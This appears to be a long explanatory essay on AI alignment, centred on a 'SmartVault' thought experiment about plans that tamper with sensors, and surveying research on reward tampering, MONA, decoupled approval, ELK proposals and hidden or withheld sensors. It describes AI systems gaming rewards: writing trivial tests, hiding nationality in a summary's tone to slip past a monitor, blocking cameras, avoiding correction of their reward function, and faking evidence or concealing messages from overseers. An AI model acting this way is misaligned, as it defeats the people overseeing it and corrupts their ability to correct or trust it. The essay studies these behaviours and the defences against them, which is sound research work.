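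A more serious error for a judge is showing contact that succeeds when it should fail. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes video models that show a completed task after the robot has missed its grasp. The researchers tested 240 action sequences from four policies on three two-armed tasks, each with an easy and a hard version. People labelled the outcome in each clip, and the researchers compared these labels with a simulator's record. For the baseline model, a line fitted to the results implies that a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. Further training to make the video follow the robot's actions cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and brought the implied success rate for such a policy close to zero.

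The model in *Physical Canvas* (2026) predicts touch as well as video. Training it with state supervision raised the average correlation with real outcomes from 0.602 to 0.885 over four tasks. The gains were largest on the test tube and block tasks and almost zero on the Rubik's Cube task, where the earlier model already did nearly as well as it could.

Errors also grow with the length of the clip. The model generates a long video in short pieces, each continuing from the one before, so a mistake in one piece carries into the next. Ma and colleagues tested several general-purpose video models on 40-second clips. The clips often began plausibly, but the viewpoint drifted, objects lost their identity and textures built up. Giving a model a memory that always includes the first frame reduced the problem. The DeepMind clips lasted eight seconds, while Chen and colleagues' model can generate 30-second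 clips. According to The Decoder, DreamDojo stays stable for more than a minute, but a stable video can still show the wrong outcome.

### How well viewers notice

Ma and colleagues collected one of the largest sets of human judgements on this kind of footage. They sampled 324,000 short generated segments from the entries of more than 100 teams in a public competition, and joined them into complete episodes of about 20 to 30 segments. Three people scored each episode independently:

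- 3: the right outcome, in a clean video
- 2: the right outcome, in a visibly flawed video
- 1: the wrong outcome, in a stable video
- 0: the wrong outcome, in a video that falls apart

Annotators assign these scores by comparing each episode with a real recording, which a person supervising an untried plan would not have. That person could notice an orange vanishing, but a video that earns a 1 may contain nothing suspicious. The people who labelled the *DreamTrue* clips had the same difficulty, since a viewer has no reason to call a clip a failure when it cleanly shows a completed task.

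Automatic checks vary a lot in quality. Ma and colleagues had an off-the-shelf vision-language model rate the physical realism of contact in the clips, and its ratings correlated slightly negatively with the human scores (−0.11). Two measures of how steady the background and textures look had stronger negative correlations, at −0.45 and −0.42. A completely still video scores high on such measures even though it doesn't reflect anything the robot does, so a looped picture of an untouched vault would score high too.

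A vision-language model that Ma and colleagues trained on human scores did much better. On more than 5,000 videos, it matched the human score exactly 87.8% of the time and was within one level 99.2% of the time. About 11% of its scores were therefore off by one level, and some of these may have reversed the verdict, because a 2 means a right outcome and a 1 means a wrong one.

Other groups tested their judges on footage of actual runs. Quevedo and colleagues found that GPT-4o recognised 95% of successful runs in LIBERO videos and 81% in videos of a real robot, and that it seldom accepted a failure as a success. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* reports a check on 48 real episodes, half of them failures. These tests show that a judge can interpret ordinary videos, but not how it handles a generated one in which a missed grasp turns into a success.

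### When a planner searches against the model

The policies discussed so far were not trained to score well with the judge. *World-Gymnast* describes training a robot policy inside a video world model, with a vision-language model rewarding clips that appear to show success. On the Bridge robot setup, this worked better than training the policy on expert demonstrations. Some optimisation against predicted footage can therefore improve real results, just as moderate searching helped in the example of the million plans.

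Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured what happens when the search continues. Their planners used *latent* world models, which predict a compressed description of each future image instead of a video that people could watch. The planners searched for actions whose predicted final image was as close as possible to an image of the goal. All the tests ran in simulators, so the researchers could execute any plan and see where it led.

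One of the planners uses the *cross-entropy method*, a common search procedure. It draws 300 action sequences at random, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. After 30 rounds, it returns the average of the final distribution as its plan. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round to see whether more searching gave better plans.

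In the Wall task, an agent has to get through a door into another room. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking. The planner found a working plan at some point for 122 of the problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of these. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

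A model can predict a good outcome for a plan because the plan works or because the prediction is too optimistic, and a longer search finds more plans with overly optimistic predictions. In the Wall task, many of the bad plans exploited a flaw in the training data, where some recorded positions did not match the images.

The model's predictions gave almost no warning that a plan would fail. Tian and colleagues tested whether the predicted distance from the goal could separate working plans from failing ones, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The predicted distance scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The predicted final states of the failing plans also looked realistic, and on Wall all but one were as close to the training data as a real frame is. Limiting the planner to actions within the range of the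 training data reduced failures on Wall but didn't eliminate them, and it didn't change the failure rate on Cube.

The researchers' remedy is a small network that estimates which movement would lead from one predicted state to the next. The planner then penalises plans whose actual movements don't match these estimates. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time. The penalty targets prediction error but not the observation gap.

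Another remedy is to train the model on the planner's own proposals. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes a planner that follows the model's gradients to improve its actions step by step. This leads it to action sequences that the training data rarely or never covered, where the model makes large errors. The researchers correct these sequences and retrain the model on the results, so that it learns about the kinds of sequences the planner tends to find. This should reduce prediction error, although in the vault it would also make the forecasts of tampered footage more accurate.

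### What the tests leave out

None of these studies lets a policy cover, block or alter a camera to get a better verdict. In the DeepMind setup, two of the cameras sit on the robot's wrists, so the policy does move them, but only as a side effect of moving the arms.

The comparisons could detect an observation gap. LIBERO can determine success from the simulated objects themselves rather than from a picture, and in *Physical Canvas* several human experts judge the real scene. If a policy had placed a photograph of a finished task in front of the lens, the predicted success rate would have been high and the real one low. The published correlations show that video models can predict the results of ordinary robot behaviour reasonably well, but the policies in these studies had little to gain from misleading a viewer.

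The training data also leaves out most camera problems. When Ma and colleagues prepared their benchmark, they removed corrupted videos, clips from cameras that were out of sync with each other, and runs whose outcome people could not agree on. This is sensible for measuring ordinary performance, but a model trained on the cleaned data will have seen few cases in which the footage and the scene disagree.

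The closest thing to such a case is in *WorldGym*, which found that "adversarial facades of objects" can distract robot policies. In the vault, the misleading appearance fools the person watching instead of the robot. The DeepMind team's method for finding dangerous behaviour could be adapted to test the vault's problem by editing a picture of the finished task into the scene, within the robot's reach, and checking whether a policy trained on judged clips learns to hold the picture up to the camera.

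## What judging a plan before it runs protects against

A person can rate a plan in *hindsight*, by watching the recording after the plan has run, or in *foresight*, by watching the predicted footage before it runs. OpenAI's grasping robot learned from hindsight ratings, while the SmartVault's owner rates in foresight. The difference matters because a plan that has already run may have changed the person rating it.

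### A bribe and a photograph

Suppose a guard rates the vault's plans, and two of them are bad. The bribe plan lets a robber take the diamond and gives the guard a share of the money. It leaves the camera alone, so the recording shows an empty pedestal. The photograph plan also lets the robber take the diamond, but it puts a picture of the diamond on its pedestal in front of the lens, and the guard gets nothing.

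If the guard rates the plans in the morning, both score well. Under the bribe plan, the guard has taken the money and calls the bare pedestal a success. Under the photograph plan, the guard honestly reports seeing a diamond on the screen. If the guard rates the plans the evening before, the bribe plan fails because the forecast shows a bare pedestal and no money has arrived. The photograph plan still scores well because its forecast shows a diamond.

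A plan could also corrupt the channel that carries the rating, for example by editing the file that stores it. That works only if the system reads the file after the plan has run.

| What the plan corrupts | Example | Rating in hindsight | Rating in foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The viewer | Bribes the guard | Good | Bad |
| The channel | Edits the stored rating | Good | Bad |
| The sensor | Puts a photograph before the lens | Good | Good |

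In the symbols used for the SmartVault, the plan turns *s* into *s′* = T(*s*, *a*). Write H with a subscript for the rating the guard would give in a particular state, and K with a subscript for whatever the channel does to the rating there. If the predictor is perfect, the two scores are:

- Hindsight: K*ₛ′*(H*ₛ′*(C(*s′*)))
- Foresight: K*ₛ*(H*ₛ*(C(*s′*)))

The plan can influence anything that depends on *s′*, the state after it runs. If the plan is judged after it runs, that includes the guard, the channel and the camera, but if it is judged beforehand, that includes only the camera.

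Like the bribe, threats and persuasion can't affect the rating if they reach the guard after it. But the guard will see a message before rating the plan if it appears in the forecast. A plan might have the camera film a note offering the guard money for approving the plan. The guard would probably report a note like that, but a more subtly persuasive video could be harder to recognise.

Repeated use opens another loophole. If the planner chooses Monday's plan to get good ratings all week, it gains from bribing the guard on Monday, because the bribed guard will rate the later plans too. This is true even though the guard rates every plan before it runs. To close the loophole, the planner has to either judge the whole week by the ratings the guard would give before Monday's plan runs, or choose Monday's plan without regard to later ratings. Each training rule described below does one of these.

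### When the forecast contains somebody else's verdict

Foresight also stops protecting the owner if the predictor forecasts a judgement that someone will make in hindsight. Suppose the predictor forecasts the report that the guard will write in the morning, instead of video, and the owner reads this predicted report in the evening and rates the plan. The bribe plan now wins, since the guard will take the money and write that the diamond is safe.

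If a plan is judged by a guard's predicted report, the guard is in effect a sensor, and bribing the guard is sensor tampering. Filming the guard reading the report aloud would not solve this. This is a reason to predict raw footage instead of people's conclusions, because a bribe changes what a guard writes but not the light that reaches a lens.

Judging raw footage still doesn't protect against the photograph plan. Christiano and colleagues want to deal with that plan by getting the predictor to reveal what it has worked out about the vault, and they rely on when and where judgements are made to deal with manipulation. An answer to the question *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge") describes the same approach. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose, and to use elicitation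 where a system understands something about an action that people don't.

### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues analyse a rule they call *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. At step *k*, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to maximize

R(S*ₖ₊₁*; Θ*ₖ₊₁*) + R(S*ₖ₊₂*; Θ*ₖ₊₂*) + …

where S is the world state at each step and Θ is the reward function installed at that step. If the agent can change Θ, it can earn more by installing a generous one. Under the current-RF rule, the agent instead maximizes

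R(S*ₖ₊₁*; Θ*ₖ*) + R(S*ₖ₊₂*; Θ*ₖ*) + …

so it scores every future state with the function in force now. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes how a system could do this, by simulating the states that would follow from different policies and scoring them with the current or initial reward function. The SmartVault's planner comes close, except that it simulates footage instead of states.

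The rule's two versions differ in whether the agent expects a change to its reward function to alter its later actions. Everitt and colleagues compare them in a small grid world where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. Visiting a user's square corrects the function, and standing on certain other squares flips the reward for rocks or for diamonds.

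- The ordinary agent sets both rewards to positive and collects everything.
- The version that anticipates changes avoids the user, so that nobody corrects its function, and collects rocks.
- The version that plans as if it would always follow its current function neither avoids the user nor touches the settings. It gets corrected along the way and collects diamonds.

If the vault's owner discovers that the guard has poor eyesight and wants to replace him, a planner that anticipates the change has a reason to prevent it. A planner that ignores future changes has no such reason, although the proof assumes that the reward function depends only on the state and doesn't itself affect the world. The choice between them depends on whether people worry more about accidental damage to the reward function or about being unable to correct it.

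Neither version prevents the photograph plan. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input, and the rule addresses only tampering with the function.

### Asking about one action while taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) look for a training rule that works even when an action corrupts the feedback that follows it. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other, called the query. The supervisor scores the query on its overall merit, including long-term consequences, and training makes the query more or less likely depending on the score.

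Let δ(*s*, *k*) be the supervisor's honest score for query *k*. The agent receives δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*, where *c* is any corruption caused by the action it took. Because the agent drew that action separately from the one it asked about, *c* raises the scores of all queries equally on average, so it doesn't affect which ones training favours.

In an invented example with two actions, the supervisor gives 1 to locking the door and 0 to pressing a button that adds 10 to every score. An agent that receives feedback on the action it takes gets 10 for the button and 1 for the lock, so it learns to press the button. If the agent instead uses decoupled approval and picks each action half the time, half the questions about the lock come after it has pressed the button. Those score 11 and the other half score 1, for an average of 6. Questions about the button average 5, so locking the door scores 1 higher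 on average, which is the true difference.

The corruption cancels only if it adds the same amount whatever the query. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. For example, a bribe would cancel out if it made the guard praise everything equally, but not if it made the guard praise bribery in particular. The supervisor must also know the environment well enough to score actions accurately. If the supervisor judged the photograph plan from its predicted footage, δ itself would be high, and there would be no corruption to cancel.

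The rule was tested in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The room stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
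| Ordinary rewards plus a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, stored out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the fall in tampering came with the switch to approval of one step at a time. Agents that optimised the supervisor's approval of each action, without decoupling, still threw around blocks they met on the way to the apples, but did not seek them out. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time. These results come from two training runs per method. The approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't test whether people could give approval that accurate.

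### MONA and its three experiments

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a training method around approval of single steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward plus all the rewards that it leads to later. MONA credits an action with only two things:

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make it without seeing the action's consequences. Monday's bribe therefore earns no credit for Tuesday's good rating, unless the overseer thinks on Monday that the bribe is a good idea.

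Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the agent's incentive to influence later rewards, but not its incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action. They call such deception single-step reward hacking, and expect it to be easier to detect than a scheme spread over many steps.

Two of the MONA experiments used a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. An automatic judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its programs earned high rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote better programs.

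In the other, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow gave the right answer 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than is possible without nationality, but almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. When the researchers changed a Welsh applicant to an English one with identical finances, the summary became more negative. MONA's model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to it.

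In the remaining experiment, an agent in a simple grid world is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects the box going in. The agent gets 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. An agent with a long enough planning horizon blocks the camera with one box so that it can score with both. MONA's agent scores once and never blocks the camera.

The protection against sensor tampering here comes from the source of the approval. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, so pushing a box in front of the camera earned none. The SmartVault's owner has no such policy to work from. The system commits to a complicated plan all at once, so the whole plan is a single step, and the owner judges it by footage that the photograph has already falsified. Breaking the plan into small steps would help only if the owner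 could understand what each step was for.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

In another loan experiment, a small change removed MONA's protection. The researchers passed each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used the result of the decision as approval, instead of asking for an estimate of whether the summary would be useful. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to that tone.

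Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval. They range from an overseer who imagines finishing the task personally to one who runs the plan in the real environment and watches what happens, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. In the fifth, the overseer lets the AI system finish the task in an accurate simulator and approves according to the result. If the simulator is perfect, this gives the system much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning.

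Rating predicted footage is close to this simulator method. The owner stays outside the simulation, so a simulated bribe doesn't reach the owner, but the simulation does include the photograph and its effect on the camera. The SmartVault is attractive because people can judge outcomes without understanding the plan, but this also puts it near the less safe end of the list.

MONA's agents are safer, but they won't learn a strategy that looks pointless to the overseer, even if it's excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 game of Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think people can still find and fix most reward hacking. They also note that MONA removes one incentive without guaranteeing good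 behaviour, since a model could pursue a multi-step scheme for reasons that its reinforcement learning didn't create.

### Futures that today's viewer cannot judge

The SmartVault's owner only has to judge whether a diamond is on a pedestal at dawn. Someone choosing between plans that unfold over thirty years may see footage of unfamiliar technology and customs. The people in it might look happy because things went well, or because someone manipulated them into liking what happened.

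Although the people in the footage know their own world, relying on their judgment brings back the problem of the bribed guard, because they live after the plan has run. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer designed to increase the number of paperclips in the world. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Judged by the viewer's later opinion, showing the advertisement was an excellent plan.

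Their proposed answer is to pass the judgement along a chain of people, each of whom only looks a short way ahead:

1. Today's person considers the possible worlds that the AI system is choosing between and picks a person in one of them to hand the decision to, usually a version of themselves from tomorrow.
2. The system predicts whom that person would pick in turn, and repeats this many times.
3. The system takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

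Each choice can be based on simple facts. For example, a person today might compare two possible versions of themselves tomorrow, one behind a locked door and one not, and notice that only the one behind the locked door got dinner. The system must also reveal whether the cameras show those people as they really are, which requires the elicitation method that Christiano and colleagues are looking for.

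The proposed defense against the advertisement is to consider the many others the viewer might have seen instead. In advance, the viewer has no strong preference between them. Almost all of the resulting future selves think filling the world with paperclips is a bad idea, and only the one who saw this particular advertisement disagrees. Averaging over the worlds that look equally good beforehand would give that opinion little weight, even if nobody understood how the manipulation worked. The people judging a world should also not be the people living in it, so that a plan can't score higher by making the inhabitants easy to please.

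Nobody in the chain has to know yet what a good distant future looks like. Until people work that out, the system would keep them safe and gather resources for their later use. The answer under *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* describes a similar hope, that AI will give people time and safety to work out what they want while keeping their options open.

### Objections to the chain

Small mistakes could accumulate. If each daily handover has a 0.1% chance of going wrong in a way that nobody later corrects, the chance of avoiding any such error over ten years, or 3,650 handovers, is under 3%. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk as essentially unavoidable, replying that people already live this way because everyone's choices today shape the person who will choose tomorrow. The comparison is fair only if the AI system doesn't make each day's choice harder.

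Averaging over possible worlds can also give the wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues describe people who slowly lose their judgement if the air's composition changes. If the system considers many possible atmospheres, most of the future selves will have lost their judgement, and the normal ones will look like the outliers. To correct for this, the system would have to favour conditions similar to what people are used to, and that requires further judgement about which similarities matter.

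Protection against an outside manipulator is even less certain. The system would have to predict what would have happened if the marketer had chosen a different advertisement. A planner already compares its own possible actions, but it may never work out the options that somebody else rejected. Christiano and colleagues think this could remain an open problem even if they solve elicitation.

People further along the chain may also find alternative futures as strange as today's viewer does, because they will have learned more but won't have lived in those futures. One reply is that each judgement only has to be about as hard as deciding what to do tomorrow, so people's reasoning doesn't need to improve as fast as the AI system's. They could also choose which influences they welcome, instead of trying to spot every attempt at manipulation. But people form their opinions by arguing with others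 who are competing to persuade them, and it's hard to separate welcome influences from unwelcome ones.

A reader of *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* raised a different objection, that some people sincerely want to hurt others to get ahead, and a system that faithfully served everyone's wishes would serve those too. The reply was that alignment isn't meant to replace the process by which people decide what to value, and that people should choose when and how AI takes part in it, without pressure to deploy a system just to stay competitive. Competitive pressure is a problem for the whole proposal, because a slow and careful chain of judgements helps only if the people who follow it can keep up with those who don't.

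## More sensors, hardened sensors and sensors the AI does not know about

Rating plans by their predicted footage doesn't protect the owner from a plan that puts a photograph in front of the lens, because the predicted footage shows the photograph too. One response is to make the footage harder to fake. The owner could add cameras, send people in to look, hide some sensors from the AI system, or protect the existing sensors better.

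Many of the known counterexamples come from the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, a post in which Christiano examines ideas that other researchers suggested. He sees two hopes behind these ideas, that other sensors or experiments could still reveal the problem when an AI system tampers with one sensor, and that hidden tampering resembles tampering that people can see. He thinks both may hold in practice, and he claims only that his counterexamples are possible, without estimating how likely they are.

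### Cameras that watch each other, and people who go and look

Suppose the owner puts a second camera on the opposite wall, so that each camera films the other. If a robber mounts a display in front of the first lens, the display appears in the second camera's footage. A plan that hides the display has to falsify the footage from both cameras at once, which is presumably harder.

Some tampering defeats any number of cameras with no extra effort. A good glass copy looks like the diamond from every angle. If all the cables run to one computer, a plan that takes over the computer falsifies every feed at once. A different kind of sensor, such as a scale under the pedestal, would catch a copy of the wrong weight, but the robber could match the weight too.

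Christiano and colleagues treat people who visit the vault and write a report as another sensor. Visitors can pick up the diamond, test it and look behind the display, and a surprise visit is hard to prepare for. In their worst case, the SmartVault, probably working with other AI systems, incapacitates the visitors and writes the report itself.

Another limit of visits is that they happen after the plan has run, so the owner learns that the diamond is gone but doesn't get it back. Rating plans by the visitor's predicted report would bring back the problem of the bribed guard, so visits are more useful as an audit. On nights when little is at stake, they can show how often the footage differs from what is in the vault.

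### The million plans with a second sensor

Suppose the owner in the million-plan example adds a second sensor, which exposes 90 of the 100 tampering plans. People now rate the forecasts for both sensors together and give those 90 plans a bad rating.

If the owner picks at random among the plans with a predicted chance above 0.5, the risk of tampering falls about tenfold, from 100 in 10,100 to 10 in 10,010. The risk stays at 100% if the owner runs the top-rated plan, because the ten remaining tampering plans still have a predicted chance of 0.999, compared with 0.90 for the honest ones.

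A planner that draws some number of plans at random and runs the best one falls between these cases:

| Plans drawn | Winner tampers, one sensor | Winner tampers, two sensors | Diamond survives, one sensor | Diamond survives, two sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 81% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% | 33% | 81% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | Almost nil | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Almost nil | Almost nil |

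The second sensor lets the planner search ten times as hard for the same risk of tampering. The safest amount of searching rises from about 460 draws to about 690, and the diamond's survival rate at that safest amount rises from 85% to 89%. An owner who keeps making the planner stronger would have to keep adding sensors.

If a third sensor caught nine of the remaining ten tampering plans, a full search would still choose the one it missed. Catching nine is optimistic, because the plans that fool two sensors probably include those that fool almost any sensor, such as the glass copy. Each new sensor may therefore catch a smaller share than the one before.

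### Sensors withheld from the planner

An extra sensor may be more useful if it doesn't influence the planner's choice. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* proposes that the predictor forecast every sensor's readings while the planner's score depends on only some of them. The owner then compares the forecasts for the scored and withheld sensors and treats a mismatch as evidence of tampering.

Let *ô*₁ be the forecast for the scored camera and *ô*₂ the forecast for the withheld one. The planner picks the plan with the highest H(*ô*₁), which doesn't depend on *ô*₂. A plan that fakes the first camera therefore scores the same whether or not it also fakes the second. If faking the second uses any time or equipment that could make the first fake more reliable, the planner won't fake the second. In the best case, the tampering is crude and the withheld camera shows it.

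Readers pointed out in the comments that a plan can fool the withheld camera by accident. For example, a screen placed far from both cameras fills both views. One reader added that the risk grows with the number of scored cameras. The easiest way to fool a single scored camera may be to cover its lens, but if the owner scores a grid of cameras and withholds a few, the easiest trick may be a counterfeit diamond, which fools the withheld cameras too. The withheld sensors should therefore be of a different kind, such as microphones. But the owner also has to know how accurate readings from the sensors relate to each other, which is simple for two identical cameras side by side and much harder for a camera and a microphone.

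A commenter also said that the precaution works only about once, and the post's author agreed. Suppose the planner in the million-plan example does not know about the second sensor. Its first choice is one of the 100 tampering plans, and the sensor exposes it 90% of the time. Shutting the project down at that point prevents the tampering. But if the owner deletes the plan and asks for the next best, the planner will keep proposing tampering plans until it reaches one that the sensor misses, after about eight rejections on average.

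Another reader thought "once" was too strict. If the owner responds to an alarm by trying a completely different approach, a clean result afterwards is still some evidence of honesty, though the evidence gets weaker each time. This reader suggested that the owner withhold several layers of sensors and check each new layer only after the earlier ones look clean. The first commenter accepted the logic but worried that a team expecting several attempts would take too many and fool itself.

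The argument about incentives also applies only to the planner. A thief wants to fool the owner, and so has a reason to falsify every sensor. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* suggests comparing the diamond with earlier footage, since a thief may not know about a tiny flaw in it. This fails if the thief has studied the diamond closely, or if the fake was in place before the first recording. A thief who can run the owner's AI system can also look up its forecast and do something different from what it predicts.

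### Sensors left out of the training data

A different proposal is to hide some sensors from the whole AI system. The owner installs extra cameras, microphones or seismographs and never trains the model to predict their readings. People check these readings before answering questions about the vault, and the owner uses their answers to train a *reporter*, an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Because these people have more information, they will sometimes notice tampering that the ordinary camera misses.

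Christiano worries that the reporter will learn to predict every sensor, including the hidden ones, and then give the answer that a person would reach after seeing them all. This reporter would match all the training answers but still be wrong whenever a plan fooled every sensor.

Predicting the extra sensors may take very little additional computation. To predict one camera's footage, the model has to work out where the robber, the display and the diamond are, and it can reuse that result for the other sensors. Suppose, for illustration, that this step takes 1,000 units of computation and turning the result into one sensor's readings takes 10 more. Predicting one sensor then takes 1,010 units and predicting ten takes 1,100, about 9% more. The model may learn which sensors exist by detecting them, or infer from the owner's past actions where they are likely to be. Its inferences don't have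 to be correct, because it can include readings for any sensor that might be there.

A reader replied that the owner controls what data the system gets. If all of it predates the new sensors and leaves out the owner's past actions, the system is unlikely to account for those particular sensors. The response was that removing knowledge of a whole kind of sensor is hard. A model that knows a lot about human civilisation will know that people can build microphones, and removing that knowledge would probably damage its other abilities.

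The same reader suggested training a judge to trust the second sensor over the first wherever they conflict. While the planner searches, the judge would receive a fixed, uneventful recording in place of the second sensor's readings, so the planner would gain nothing by fooling that sensor. But the judge also couldn't use the second sensor to mark down plans that fool the first, so the planner could choose such plans as freely as before. The second sensor would be useful only for a separate check, like the withheld sensors above.

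### Asking about sensors that nobody built

The owner could go further and train a model to predict any sensor's reading from a written description of the sensor. Engineers would install randomly chosen sensors, record their readings, and train the model on them. People could then ask the model what hundreds of other sensors would have shown.

In training, however, every sensor the model had to predict existed. If the model can tell that a described sensor doesn't exist, it may forecast what the dataset would contain if someone had entered a false description. A second problem arises if the AI system searches for sensors and corrupts any it finds. If there had been a camera in the corner, the system would have corrupted its picture, so a corrupted picture is arguably the correct forecast.

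In an extreme case, no sensor would help. Christiano imagines tiny machines that take apart everything in the room and replace it with replicas. If a visitor broke a replica egg, the machines would make the sound of cracking and produce a yolk. The case counts against a proposal only if people can see nothing suspicious in the actions that build such machines, and he puts the burden on the proposal's defenders to show that this can't happen.

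One commenter suggested using doctored recordings to teach the model what an ideal sensor would show. A robotic arm damages a microphone, engineers replace it with an identical one, and they splice the recordings so that the microphone seems to have recovered. A model trained on many such examples should learn to predict what a sensor would pick up if tampering had no lasting effect on it. The reply was that the model might instead learn to imitate whatever process produced the recordings. Training a system to report what an ideal sensor would show seems to run into the same difficulties as training it to report what is really going on.

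### Experiments that an AI system designs

The owner can also investigate after the plan has run. If the diamond appears to be on its pedestal and all the sensors seem to work, the owner could ask another AI system to design an experiment that would prove otherwise. The system might explain step by step how to build an X-ray machine, which would show an empty room.

The experiment fails if the tampering also affects the instruments that record its results, or the tools for carrying it out. The owner might order one test and see something else entirely. A possible safeguard is to run the experiment through the same sensors and actuators that the vault's AI system uses, since damaging those would hurt the system too. Christiano gives three reasons why this may not be enough:

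- The system may have built other tools or copies of itself, and may no longer depend on the original equipment.
- It could make a video look innocent to people while hiding the real information in tiny variations that only it reads.
- It might have reason to tamper even at some cost to its own abilities.

A second worry is that an AI system that gets credit for producing alarming evidence could fabricate it in an untouched vault. If it can do that whatever state the vault is in, the evidence doesn't show whether the vault was tampered with. Restricting the AI to steps that people fully understand would prevent this, but a human experimenter would then be competing with a very capable manipulator.

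Someone might try to tell real evidence from fabricated evidence by length, on the theory that revealing existing tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. Christiano answers with an imaginary system that needs N steps to undo tampering that took 10N + 100 steps. In his example, a simple tampering attempt takes 200 steps and 10 steps to undo. Longer attempts are harder to undo:

| Steps spent tampering | Steps needed to reveal it | Steps needed to fake evidence in an untouched vault |
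|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 200 |
| 1,100 | 100 | 200 |
| 2,100 | 200 | 200 |
| 3,100 | 300 | 200 |

According to the post, the test already fails at 1,100 steps, but if tampering from scratch takes 200 steps, the test does not fail until 2,100. The objection still holds, because the owner would detect careless tampering, while the most thorough tampering would look no more suspicious than an untouched vault.

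### Comparing a plan with similar plans

Another approach relies on the idea that anyone who fakes a picture has to choose what it shows. If a plan sends a stored image of the diamond to the owner's screen, a slightly altered version might send an image of a diamond floating in the air. The predicted footage for the altered plan would show something impossible, so the owner could reject the original too, without understanding how either plan works. The owner could also stop a plan halfway and check whether something suspicious is about to happen.

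This requires that small changes to a plan turn hidden tampering into visible tampering, but Christiano describes plans for which they don't. For example, an AI system could begin by fixing a *hash*, a short code calculated from its next 50,000 actions, and installing a device that cuts power to its motors unless its later actions match the code. Changing action 34,279 to alter the fake picture would trip the device and stop the system, so no tampering would happen and every nearby plan would look harmless.

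A more realistic version doesn't need such a device. In a chaotic environment, a change at step 17 may affect what is possible at step 140, so a plan that ends with a slightly different picture may need different actions from the start. The AI system could then recognise a similarity between two plans whose individual actions look unrelated to a person.

Comparing plans has the same effect on the search as adding a sensor. If 90 of the 100 tampering plans each have a similar plan that is visibly faulty, the owner can reject those 90, but a planner that runs the top-rated plan will then choose one of the other ten.

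### Random signals that a recording cannot echo

Control engineers have long worked on a related problem in industrial plants. In a *replay attack*, an intruder records the sensor readings during normal operation and feeds them back to the operators while sabotaging the plant. *Secure control against replay attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2009) compares this to intruders who record and replay security video. The remedy, called *physical watermarking*, is to add a secret random signal to the actuator commands and check that the sensor readings respond to it.

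The owner could install a lamp in the vault that is randomly set to on or off every second. A replay would show an old pattern instead of the current one. The chance that the two patterns match for 20 seconds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

In a factory, the signal has to be small so that it doesn't disturb production, and noise partly hides it. Let W be the variance that the signal adds to the readings and N the variance of the noise. The operator subtracts the expected effect of the signal from each reading. If the readings are live, only noise is left, with variance N. If they are a replay, they still contain the old signal, and the operator has subtracted a new signal that they never contained, so the variance is N + 2W.

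If W is a tenth of N, a replay raises the variance by 20%. Suppose the operator collects 1,000 independent readings and sounds an alarm if the variance is more than 10% above normal. This gives a false alarm about 1.5% of the time and misses about 3% of replays. A stronger signal or more readings would reduce both errors.

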